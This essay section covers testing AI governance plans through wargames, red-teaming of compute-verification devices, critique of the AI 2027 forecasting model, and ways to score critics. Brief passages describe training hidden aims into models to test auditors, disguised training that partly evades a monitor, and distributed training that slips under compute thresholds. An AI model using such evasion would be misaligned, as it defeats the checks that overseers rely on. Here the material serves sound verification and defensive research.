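*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play countries and technology companies competing to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Across sessions, companies tended to side with their own governments and to stress safety in public while neglecting it internally. Players often stole each other's AI models or research secrets. Governments sometimes agreed to slow down, but deception was common even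 then. A treaty designer can use these patterns as a list of attacks and ask how the treaty would cope with each.

Running the same exercise with different groups also shows whether a result depended on who took part. RAND runs exercises in which participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran one scenario ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, who had to respond to a pandemic caused by a virus that AI had helped create (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 2026). Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran another scenario four times (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025).

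Some groups use exercises to test their own strategies. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes one held in Warsaw in September 2025, in which 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement tested whether their usual methods would work if AI advanced quickly during an international crisis. In the game, wars and food shortages repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and mass protests struggled against government crackdowns. This is a useful warning, but its importance depends on how likely such crises are, which the exercise can't show.

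The players also aren't the people they represent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Players who know less about China presumably do worse at playing its leaders. The game also starts from conditions that resemble a race, so we should expect its players to race. The findings come from interviews with the three people who had led most of the sessions. They said that running the game had made them much more worried about a war over AI, which may be because they learned something about the world or because they became more familiar with their own game's assumptions.

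There is little evidence on whether the results of such exercises match later events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described their study as the first to report results from using games to anticipate AI's future, so there is no long record to check. One pattern they reported occurred soon afterwards. In the game, American AI policy could suffer when an election moved power to the right. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report their largest training runs. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, so anyone who read it could have predicted this without playing. As with the SIGMA games, a fair test would have to count the predictions that failed too, and compare the players with forecasters who had never played.

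Older war games have a similar problem. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that officers had played out the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. But if people play enough versions of a war, one will probably resemble the real one. The games may have prepared the officers well, but the officers couldn't have learned from them beforehand which version to expect.

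### Handing part of a plan to technical red-teamers

Nobody can test a whole treaty before countries sign it, but parts of a treaty may depend on machines and numbers that engineers can test now. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists claims that an agreement might require a country to prove, such as that a group of chips is only running existing models and not training new ones. Experimenters can test a monitoring device by running a job themselves, so that they know the right answer, and then trying to make the device give the wrong one. Researchers use the same idea when they train a hidden aim into a model to see whether auditors find it.

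*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a monitor for hidden training through five rounds of attack and improvement. The monitor was 98.2% accurate overall but only 43% to 87% accurate on the hardest disguised cases. Treaty designers can use this result immediately. It suggests that such a monitor would be valuable but they shouldn't rely on it alone.

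The compute thresholds in laws and treaties can be tested too. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that they work only if training a dangerous model requires a large, monitored cluster of chips and any model trained below the threshold is safe. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to estimate that a developer could evade the threshold in one proposed treaty with $1.6 million of hardware, the one in the EU AI Act with $31 million, and the one in California's law SB 53 with $3.8 billion. A simulation is weaker evidence than a demonstration, but anyone can rerun this one with the treaty amendment that Rahman also proposed. The critic of Phase 0 could not repeat a test this way with a Chinese regulator.

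It matters who does the testing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project in which the company builds verification devices and a government-funded research institute tries to break them. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to the company first, and both agreed before testing to publish the results, including failures. The devices have to show where a set of chips is, what the chips are doing and which model they are running. The targets include estimating computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. The company set out these rules at the start of the project, so they don't yet show that the devices work. It also says that 16 chips are far from the scale of a leading AI data centre, and that nobody has worked out how to scale the system up to 100,000.

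Engineers can red-team a device before anyone builds it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya published a draft design and asked experts to find its mistakes, hoping for "red-teaming on the drawing board" before any in the laboratory. He describes a difficulty familiar from judges, which is that a mismatch reported by the device may come from cheating, a hardware fault or a software error. If inspectors treated every fault as a violation, an agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every mismatch as a fault, cheats would escape. He therefore wants engineers to find out which false alarms are common before anyone relies on the system.

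### What no present check reaches

Even a device that survives every attack covers only the chips it is attached to. Lucid Computing says its system can't detect what happens on chips that a country hasn't declared. Tests of today's models also can't show that models trained below a compute threshold will still be safe in ten years, because developers may find ways to do more with the same compute.

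A device that detects a breach can't make anyone act on it. The website Algorism calls *AI 2040* the best blueprint anyone has published, but describes its weakest link as people's conduct, not technology. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council in 1993, and the United States negotiated a freeze on the plutonium programme in 1994, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors' measurements were good enough to detect the breach, but testing their equipment more thoroughly wouldn't have shown how governments would respond.

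Planners can fix factual errors, contradictions and loopholes as critics find them, so the objections left after several rounds of criticism will mostly be predictions about behaviour and disagreements about values. Even if ControlAI fixed every fault in Phase 0 that anyone could demonstrate today, critics could still doubt that China and the United States would comply with the treaty in its fifteenth year.

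## Scoring critiques before the outcome is known

A planner deciding which critics of *A Narrow Path* to believe can't wait until 2045 to see who was right. The planner can instead use a proxy score, which is based on something that should track the outcome but can be measured before the outcome is known. For example, the planner could score a critic's forecasts of nearer events, or measure how closely the critic's probabilities agree with those of other capable people. To find out how thoroughly critics have searched a plan, the planner could plant errors in it or compare the flaws that two independent teams found.

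### Turning an objection into dated forecasts

The critic of Phase 0 thought that a Chinese regulator would give in to a favoured laboratory. To make that objection scorable, the critic has to use it to predict events that can be checked within a year or two. For example, the critic might give a 10% probability that, by the end of 2027, a Chinese regulator will publicly penalise one of the country's leading AI laboratories for breaking a safety rule.

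The planner can then grade the forecast by its squared error, called the Brier score, as Tetlock and colleagues graded the old nuclear forecasts. Lower scores are better. The critic gets (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if a regulator penalises a laboratory and 0.01 if not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. Suppose a critic believes the probability is *q* but states *p*. The critic's expected score is

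*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Nothing the critic states can change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is smallest when *p* equals *q*. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) also uses the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is proper too, but it penalizes misplaced certainty much more. Someone who gives 1% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

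A good score on the near-term question helps the planner only if the question bears on the objection. Suppose the planner thinks the objection is as likely to be right as wrong, and that a regulator has a 10% chance of penalising a laboratory by the end of 2027 if the objection is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. If the penalty comes, the planner should lower the probability that the objection is right from 50% to 20%. If it doesn't, the planner should raise that probability only to 60%, because there would probably be no penalty either way. The 10% and the 40% are also guesses. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose that skilled forecasters predict each other's judgements of how much a question would reveal, which would at least show whether the planner's guesses are unusual.

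Critics shouldn't choose their own questions. A critic who gives 99% to forty almost certain events will get an excellent Brier score without showing any skill at forecasting. If the planner writes the questions and every critic answers the same ones, the scores are comparable.

### *AI 2027* and the critique of its model

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, makes many checkable predictions. A statistical model supported its central date, March 2027, for when an AI would code far faster and more cheaply than an AI company's human staff. The statistical model extended measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and an AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes a given share of the time. The AI Futures Project used the horizon for 80% success and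 started it at 15 minutes.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym took the model apart. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrated on a curve to which the forecasters had given about 40% of the probability. On this curve the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings together therefore take

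4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The formula gives an infinite horizon after less than four years, whatever the starting length. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. Peter Johnson, a Reddit user whom titotal credited, had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

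The AI Futures Project admitted to Johnson that it had implemented the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way". It still thought accelerating growth was a real possibility, and said it relied more on a second model. But titotal found faults there too. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, and readers would assume that the simulation used this fit. In the code, the forecasters had set the date by hand, and one of them expected AI to reach the test's threshold well before the date implied by the fitted curve. A graph that the project's members had shared as the project's prediction came from neither model.

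Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, read the critique before publication and agreed to remove one of the arguments for the curve. He also ran the simulation, compared the results with the graph, and agreed that the graph didn't represent the model. titotal wrongly accused the project of leaving a parameter out of its write-up, then found it in a table and apologised. The AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model on 31 December 2025. These disputes could be settled before 2027 because they were about code, graphs and arithmetic.

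People disagreed more about whether the faults mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a blog post that weighed both sides, welcomed the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. That dispute is about how much evidence a forecast needs, so neither checking the code nor waiting for the outcome can settle it.

### Grading the scenario

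In February 2026, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had led work on the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
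| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the graders grouped the predictions into categories before averaging to keep that subject from dominating. Averaging the 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders published all these figures and explained their preference, but a critic and a planner should agree on the method before they see the results.

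titotal's complaint about the graph also turned out to affect the grade. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. Readers who remembered the graph would think the scenario had been much too fast, and readers who ran the code would think it had been right.

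Being on schedule in 2025 doesn't answer titotal's main objection, that the forecasters had no good reason to choose that curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Forecasts for 2025 from either curve would have earned nearly the same score.

The measurements may also become unreliable before the curves separate. In the original model's typical run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Other predictions for 2026 are easier to check. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue, and Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65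 billion, source says*, reported that Anthropic had passed that figure by the end of July. The scenario therefore appears to have underestimated revenue growth, although it overestimated progress on a coding test.

The project also invited sceptics to bet. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would turn out less accurate than an earlier one by Kokotajlo. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure. Bets reveal confidence as stated probabilities do, and people who exaggerate their confidence can expect to lose money. Someone still has to decide which scenario was more accurate, so the two sides agreed on a panel drawn from three named people and the three best AI models in April 2028. The AI Futures Project noticed that most of the bets it was offered depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028,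 so a critic who placed ten of them would still get only about one independent verdict.

### Whether near-term accuracy carries over

A planner who uses forecasts with specific dates assumes that critics who are right about next year are also more likely to be right about 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in 2022 partly to test this assumption. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 89 experts took part. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither group persuaded the other. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

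By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. So in this data, forecasters' short-term records would not have helped a planner decide whether to worry about extinction.

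Short-term skill could still help with long-term questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so any correlation with skill would have been hard to detect. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. A planner with ten critics would probably do better to combine their probabilities than to look for the best critic.

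Superforecasters and experts also differed more on AI than their overall scores suggest. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability (Brier score 0.95, log score 3.8) and experts 8.6% (Brier score 0.84, log score 2.5). Across this result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The AI questions matter more to a planner with a strategy for AI, but all four reflect the same surprise, so they are weak evidence that the experts will be right about the next one. More questions will resolve in 2030.

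Dated scoring doesn't work for some objections, even in principle. If a critic correctly predicts that a plan will end in human extinction, nobody will be around to pay the critic. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking a firm's employees how likely it is to go bankrupt and paying them afterwards. They will be paid only if the firm survives, so they do best by saying the risk is zero.

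### Scoring critics by agreement

If no event will settle a question in time, forecasters can be scored against other people's answers. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Each person's score is the squared distance between their prediction and that median. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that a forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and judge well can do no better than to work out the truth.

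They acknowledge that this depends on what people expect of each other. In their example, three forecasters get a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. If all three lazily answer zero, none gains by changing their answer. If everyone knows that at least one always does serious research, the others have to do it too to win the prize.

Reciprocal scoring can also be used for questions about policies that are never adopted. An organiser might ask how many people will die of a disease if the government requires masks, and how many if it doesn't. But governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who believes that masks work could still predict more deaths with the rule than without it. A question about an AI treaty would have the same problem, because governments are more likely to sign one when AI looks dangerous.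 To avoid this, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. No one will ever observe that world, so ordinary scoring, which compares forecasts with what happened, can't be used.

Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the money would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group had the same prizes, awarded at random. The main measure compared forecasters' errors with those of the random-prize group, and lower scores were better. The median score was −0.53 for the group judged on accuracy, −0.52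 for the group judged on agreement with the superforecasters and −0.34 for the random-prize group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group judged on agreement did slightly worse than the group judged on accuracy.

Lehmann points out that the study didn't quite follow the method Karger and colleagues propose, in which two similar groups predict each other. Its participants predicted superforecasters, who they could assume would be close to the truth. The study shows that people make about as much effort when a respected panel's answers are used in place of the facts, but not that two similar groups would reach the truth by predicting each other.

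In the second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a package of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 that year. As the teams predicted, later research found little benefit from banning large gatherings, but the evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker than the teams had expected, perhaps because the real orders were less strict.

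The forecasters also predicted how many people would die without any new policy, which could later be checked against actual deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but just under 379,000 people died in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. These errors show why a planner shouldn't treat agreement between skilled teams as if it were the outcome, though they don't show that the ranking was wrong.

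### What agreement costs a dissenter

Suppose a critic thinks a treaty has a 0.6 chance of collapsing within ten years, and the reference group's median estimate is 0.1. Under reciprocal scoring, the critic's penalty is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. The Brier score can't be calculated until the treaty collapses or the ten years pass.

| | Critic says 0.6 | Group says 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the treaty collapses | 0.16 | 0.81 |
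| Brier score if it survives | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Reciprocal score of the critic, either way | 0.25 | – |

If a critic believes the probability is 0.6 but expects the group to say 0.1, the best answer under reciprocal scoring is 0.1, which has an expected penalty of zero. Under the Brier score, the critic's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49 for saying 0.1. Pretending to agree therefore raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.25, the same amount that reciprocal scoring adds for dissenting.

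In the mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use to defend the method, forecasters care about the truth for its own sake as well as the prize, so they state a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they expect from the group. A critic whose own estimate is 0.6, who expects 0.1 from the group, and who gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth would state (0.6 + 3 × 0.1) / 4, or about 0.23. This does no harm in the model because each forecaster expects the others to be unbiased and therefore to agree, but a critic who thinks the experts share a mistake doesn't expect agreement.

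In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They put the average difference at about 15%.

Private knowledge causes the same trouble. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read an important article in a language that few people know. If the other team is unlikely to have found it, the forecaster does best to ignore it. They propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. But a critic of a treaty may know something from working in a Chinese ministry. If each member of the other team has a 0.1% chance of knowing it, the chance that none of the 50 does is about 95%. The other team may also hear the fact and not believe it, as happened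 with George Ball's warnings about Vietnam.

Reciprocal scoring can therefore show a planner what capable people would conclude from what most of them know. Planners shouldn't use it to decide whether to listen to a lone critic, because it gives a rare insight the same score as a strange mistake.

### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people by comparing their answers with other people's. The simplest method pays two people when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of two people labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species but doubts that the other player will is more likely to be paid for writing just "lynx".

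Other methods are designed to protect the minority. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 20% of a panel say that a treaty would fail through concealment, but the panel predicted on average that 10% would. Each of them scores ln(0.20/0.10), or about 0.69. The other 80% score ln(0.80/0.90), or about −0.12, because the panel had predicted 90%. Everyone also gets a score for the accuracy of their predictions. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so an answer that is more common than predicted probably reflects real information. The method helps a minority that is larger than the panel predicted, but not a lone critic.

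The evidence on such scores is mixed. Wang and colleagues used five peer prediction methods to score forecasters in 14 existing sets of forecasts, without looking at the outcomes. Combining only the top scorers' forecasts gave more accurate results than four standard ways of combining everyone's. This suggests that with enough questions, agreement with peers is some evidence of skill. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tests whether the scores fairly measure the quality of each person's work, using simulations and real data from students who graded each other. Most methods did poorly compared with simple baselines, and the ones that measured quality best were also the easiest to game. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some methods both better at measuring quality and harder to game.

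These results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues only needed to identify a group that was better than average. A student grades a few pieces of work on each of perhaps ten assignments, and the score has to be fair to that student. Scoring one critic of one treaty is more like scoring the student. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods, doesn't yet recommend using any of them in policy or business. The evidence for them is sparse, and most are too complicated for participants to tell how to earn the reward, so the reward can't affect what they do.

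Lehmann also notes that proper scoring rules still work if there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. A planner could ask critics for probabilities on ten factual premises that would be expensive to investigate, then draw one at random, pay investigators to settle it, and score everyone on that. The critics would have to take all ten seriously. This works for premises that investigators could settle, such as whether existing monitoring equipment can detect a certain kind of computing, but not for premises about events in 2045.

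Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, address the dissenter's problem differently, by letting later forecasters learn from the dissenter. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state their own probability. After each one, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, because the person who made it had seen all the others. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone before them gets a payment for how much closer they moved the market to the final forecast. If someone moves it from *a* to *b* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is proportional to

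*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

If the critic moves the market from 0.1 to 0.6 and persuades later forecasters enough that it ends at 0.5, the critic gains 0.49. If they ignore the critic and it ends at 0.1, the critic loses 0.55. The critic gains whenever the final forecast is above about 0.31. A critic can therefore gain by dissenting, provided that later forecasters take the dissent seriously.

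Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium of this game, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, that they shared the same beliefs before receiving their own information, and that their pieces of information are independent of one another given the truth. Under these assumptions, a forecaster can work out from the previous person's number alone what that person knew. Participants in the existential-risk tournament didn't behave like this, and went on disagreeing. If the next person in the market thinks the critic is wrong about the world, they can learn very little from the critic's 0.6.

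### Planted flaws

Agreement scores don't measure whether critics would notice a real fault. To test this, an organiser can plant one, as researchers do when they train a hidden aim into a model. Medical journals have tested their reviewers this way for decades. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the British Medical Journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two on average, and 16% noticed none.

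Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fake paper with ten major errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. About two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, gave 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some then received training, which helped only slightly. Reviewers found about three errors in the last paper.

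These reviewers were competent and the errors were in a field they knew, so a planner who sends a treaty to three experts and gets back a short list of objections should assume that the experts missed many flaws. If each expert independently found 29% of the flaws, as Schroter's reviewers did at first, the three together would find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%.

The organiser of an exercise could seed a plan with flaws in the same way. For *A Narrow Path*, they might change a figure so that two licensing thresholds no longer match, give a duty to an agency that the plan never creates, or add an exemption that lets a laboratory split one training run into several. Someone outside the exercise should first confirm that each change is a flaw. The organiser would then give the critics the seeded version, record which changes they found, and remove all the changes before passing the plan on.

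The share of planted flaws that critics find gives an estimate of how many real flaws remain undiscovered. If they find *s* of *S* planted flaws and *n* real ones, they have found about *s*/*S* of the real flaws too, so the plan has about *nS*/*s* real flaws in total. For example, if they find six of eight planted flaws and 15 real ones, the estimated total is 20, which leaves about five undiscovered. If they find the same 15 real flaws but only two of the eight planted ones, the estimated total is 60.

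Counting only the planted flaws that critics find would reward a critic who objects to every sentence. Similarly, a judge of model attacks that labels every attack a success will catch all the real successes. The organiser should therefore also count objections to passages that outside experts have already confirmed are sound.

The estimate also depends on planted and real flaws being equally hard to find. Planted ones may be easier, because the organiser thought of them and may have made them more obvious than real mistakes. A more serious problem is that an organiser can plant only flaws that someone can confirm today, such as a contradiction, a wrong number, a missing legal power or a loophole. Nobody can plant a false prediction about how Beijing will behave in 2040, because nobody knows yet which predictions are false. Finding every planted flaw is therefore evidence that a critic reads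 carefully, but not that they can judge how governments will behave.

The organiser could get closer by using plans whose outcomes are already known, with the names and dates removed. The torpedo experiment used a real project in much this way. Treaties are harder to disguise, because critics who know enough to judge an arms control agreement will probably recognise an old one and remember how it ended.

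### Overlap between independent teams

Two teams can estimate how many flaws they have both missed, even if no one planted flaws for them to find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a plan, another team working separately finds 10, and four are on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's ten, or 40%. If those ten are a fair sample of all the flaws in the plan, the first team found about 40% of the total, so the total is about 12 / 0.4 = 30. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* flaws and share *c*, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

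The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It would be 40 if the teams had shared three flaws and 24 if they had shared five. A version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives about 28, and the upper end of its usual 95% confidence interval is about 41.

The larger problem is that the teams' discoveries are rarely independent. Suppose the plan has another 30 flaws that neither team can see, perhaps because nobody on either team knows how Chinese local government works. The true total is then 60, but the teams' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 30, as it would be if there were a thousand such flaws.

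The estimate can be too low even when each team has some chance of finding every flaw. Suppose a plan has 10 obvious flaws, each of which a team finds with probability 0.8, and 50 subtle ones, each of which it finds with probability 0.08. On average, each team finds eight obvious flaws and four subtle ones, 12 in all. Two teams share about 6.4 obvious flaws but only 0.3 subtle ones, so the formula gives 12 × 12 / 6.7, or about 21, when the true total is 60. The estimate is low because both teams found most of the obvious flaws, and the large overlap made it look as if few flaws were left.

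Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand et al., 2000) found that with too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. It recommended a version that allows some faults to be harder to find than others, which needs more than two inspectors.

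The critics of *AI 2027* show why a strategy critique is likely to have the same problem. Johnson, titotal and a third analyst, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, all attacked the accelerating curve. The curve was an easy flaw to spot. The third analyst had set its probability to about zero because it looked suspicious, but admitted missing several of the other problems that titotal found. Johnson's experiment had prompted titotal to look more closely at the curve, so their agreement wasn't independent. People who criticise AI strategy often read the same blogs and know each other, so a planner who compares their lists will tend to underestimate how many flaws they have all missed.

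Other mistakes push the estimate up. If two teams describe the same flaw in different words and the planner counts it twice, the overlap looks too small and the total too large. The same happens if the teams divide the plan between them, or if each list includes several wrong objections, since two teams are less likely to make the same mistake than to find the same real flaw. So a planner should match the lists carefully, throw out objections that fail a quick check, and have both teams read the whole plan. After that, the remaining errors mostly lower the estimate, so the planner can treat it as a rough minimum.

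Teams with different backgrounds are less likely to share blind spots. A team of former Chinese officials and a team of chip engineers would probably share few objections, so the formula would give a high total. That total would be less meaningful, because the small overlap would partly reflect the teams' different expertise, but their combined lists would cover more of the plan.

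## Telling cheap objections from decisive ones

Comparing two teams' lists might leave a planner with 18 real flaws in a plan, and the planner still has to work out which ones should change anything. A decisive objection, if true, should change the planner's choice or the plan, while a cheap one takes little effort to make and should change neither.

Some decisive objections take little effort to find. A reader might need only a minute to notice that a treaty gives its inspectors no right to enter a data centre. An objection can also take a lot of work without being decisive. A critic might spend a year proving that a plan will cost twice as much as expected, and the planner might still have no better option.

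### What an objection is worth

Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of success and the best alternative has 25%. A critic raises an objection that is 40% likely to be true. If it's true, the plan's chance falls to 10% and the alternative's stays the same. The planner's 30% already averages over both possibilities, so if the objection is false, the plan's chance is (0.30 − 0.4 × 0.10) / 0.6, or about 43.3%.

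| | Plan | Alternative | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection is true (40%) | 10% | 25% | Alternative |
| Objection is false (60%) | 43.3% | 25% | Plan |
| Nobody knows yet | 30% | 25% | Plan |

A planner who has to choose now should keep the plan. A planner who can find out first will switch if the objection is true and keep the plan if it's false, so the chance of success rises to 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 43.3% = 36%. The gain of six points is the value of information, which is how much better the planner can expect a decision to turn out if someone answers a question before the planner decides. In general,

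value of information = *q* × max(*A*₁, *B*₁) + (1 − *q*) × max(*A*₀, *B*₀) − max(*A*, *B*),

where *q* is the probability that the objection is true, *A*₁ and *B*₁ are the two options' chances of success if it is, *A*₀ and *B*₀ are their chances if it isn't, and *A* and *B* are their chances before anyone knows. The formula also works with other measures of how well things turn out, which matters when one plan would fail more gently than the other.

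The objection is 40% likely to be true, and the planner should switch to the alternative only if that probability rises above 55%. An investigation is therefore useful only if it could do that. If investigators give the right answer 80% of the time, the planner should follow their advice, and the chance of success rises 2.6 points to 32.6%. If they are right only 60% of the time, even a report that the objection is true raises its probability to just 50%, so the planner keeps the plan either way and the investigation doesn't help. If the investigation takes two years and the wait lowers every option's chance of success by six points, even a perfect answer gives no net gain.

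Suppose the critic says that international coordination is hard, and that this would hurt the plan and the alternative equally. If the objection is true, the plan has an 18% chance of success and the alternative 13%. If it's false, they have 38% and 33%. The plan leads by five points in both cases, so the value of information is zero. The planner now expects failure more often but has no reason to switch.

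The planner can also repair the plan. Suppose the repaired plan would have a 35% chance of success if the first objection is true. Learning whether it is true then raises the chance of success to 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 43.3% = 40%, a gain of ten points instead of six. If an unnecessary repair lowers the chance by only two points, repairing without investigating gives 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 41.3%, or about 38.8%, which is better than investigating and then switching.

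Easy repairs to a plan are most useful when an objection predicts behaviour, because nobody can check the prediction before the plan begins. The critic of Phase 0 suggested replacing China's independent regulator with outside verification. That change would help if the critic is right about Chinese regulators and would probably have little downside if not. An objection that counts equally against every option can also be useful if it leads to a repair. For example, a planner who accepts that coordination is hard might add rewards for the first countries to sign.

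### Asking forecasters for the numbers

Planners have to get figures like the 40% and the 10% from someone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the existential-risk tournament, has tried asking experts and forecasters. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers developed 75 questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters estimated how the answer to each question would change their own forecast of extinction, and the researchers used those estimates to calculate each question's value of information. The average question due to resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

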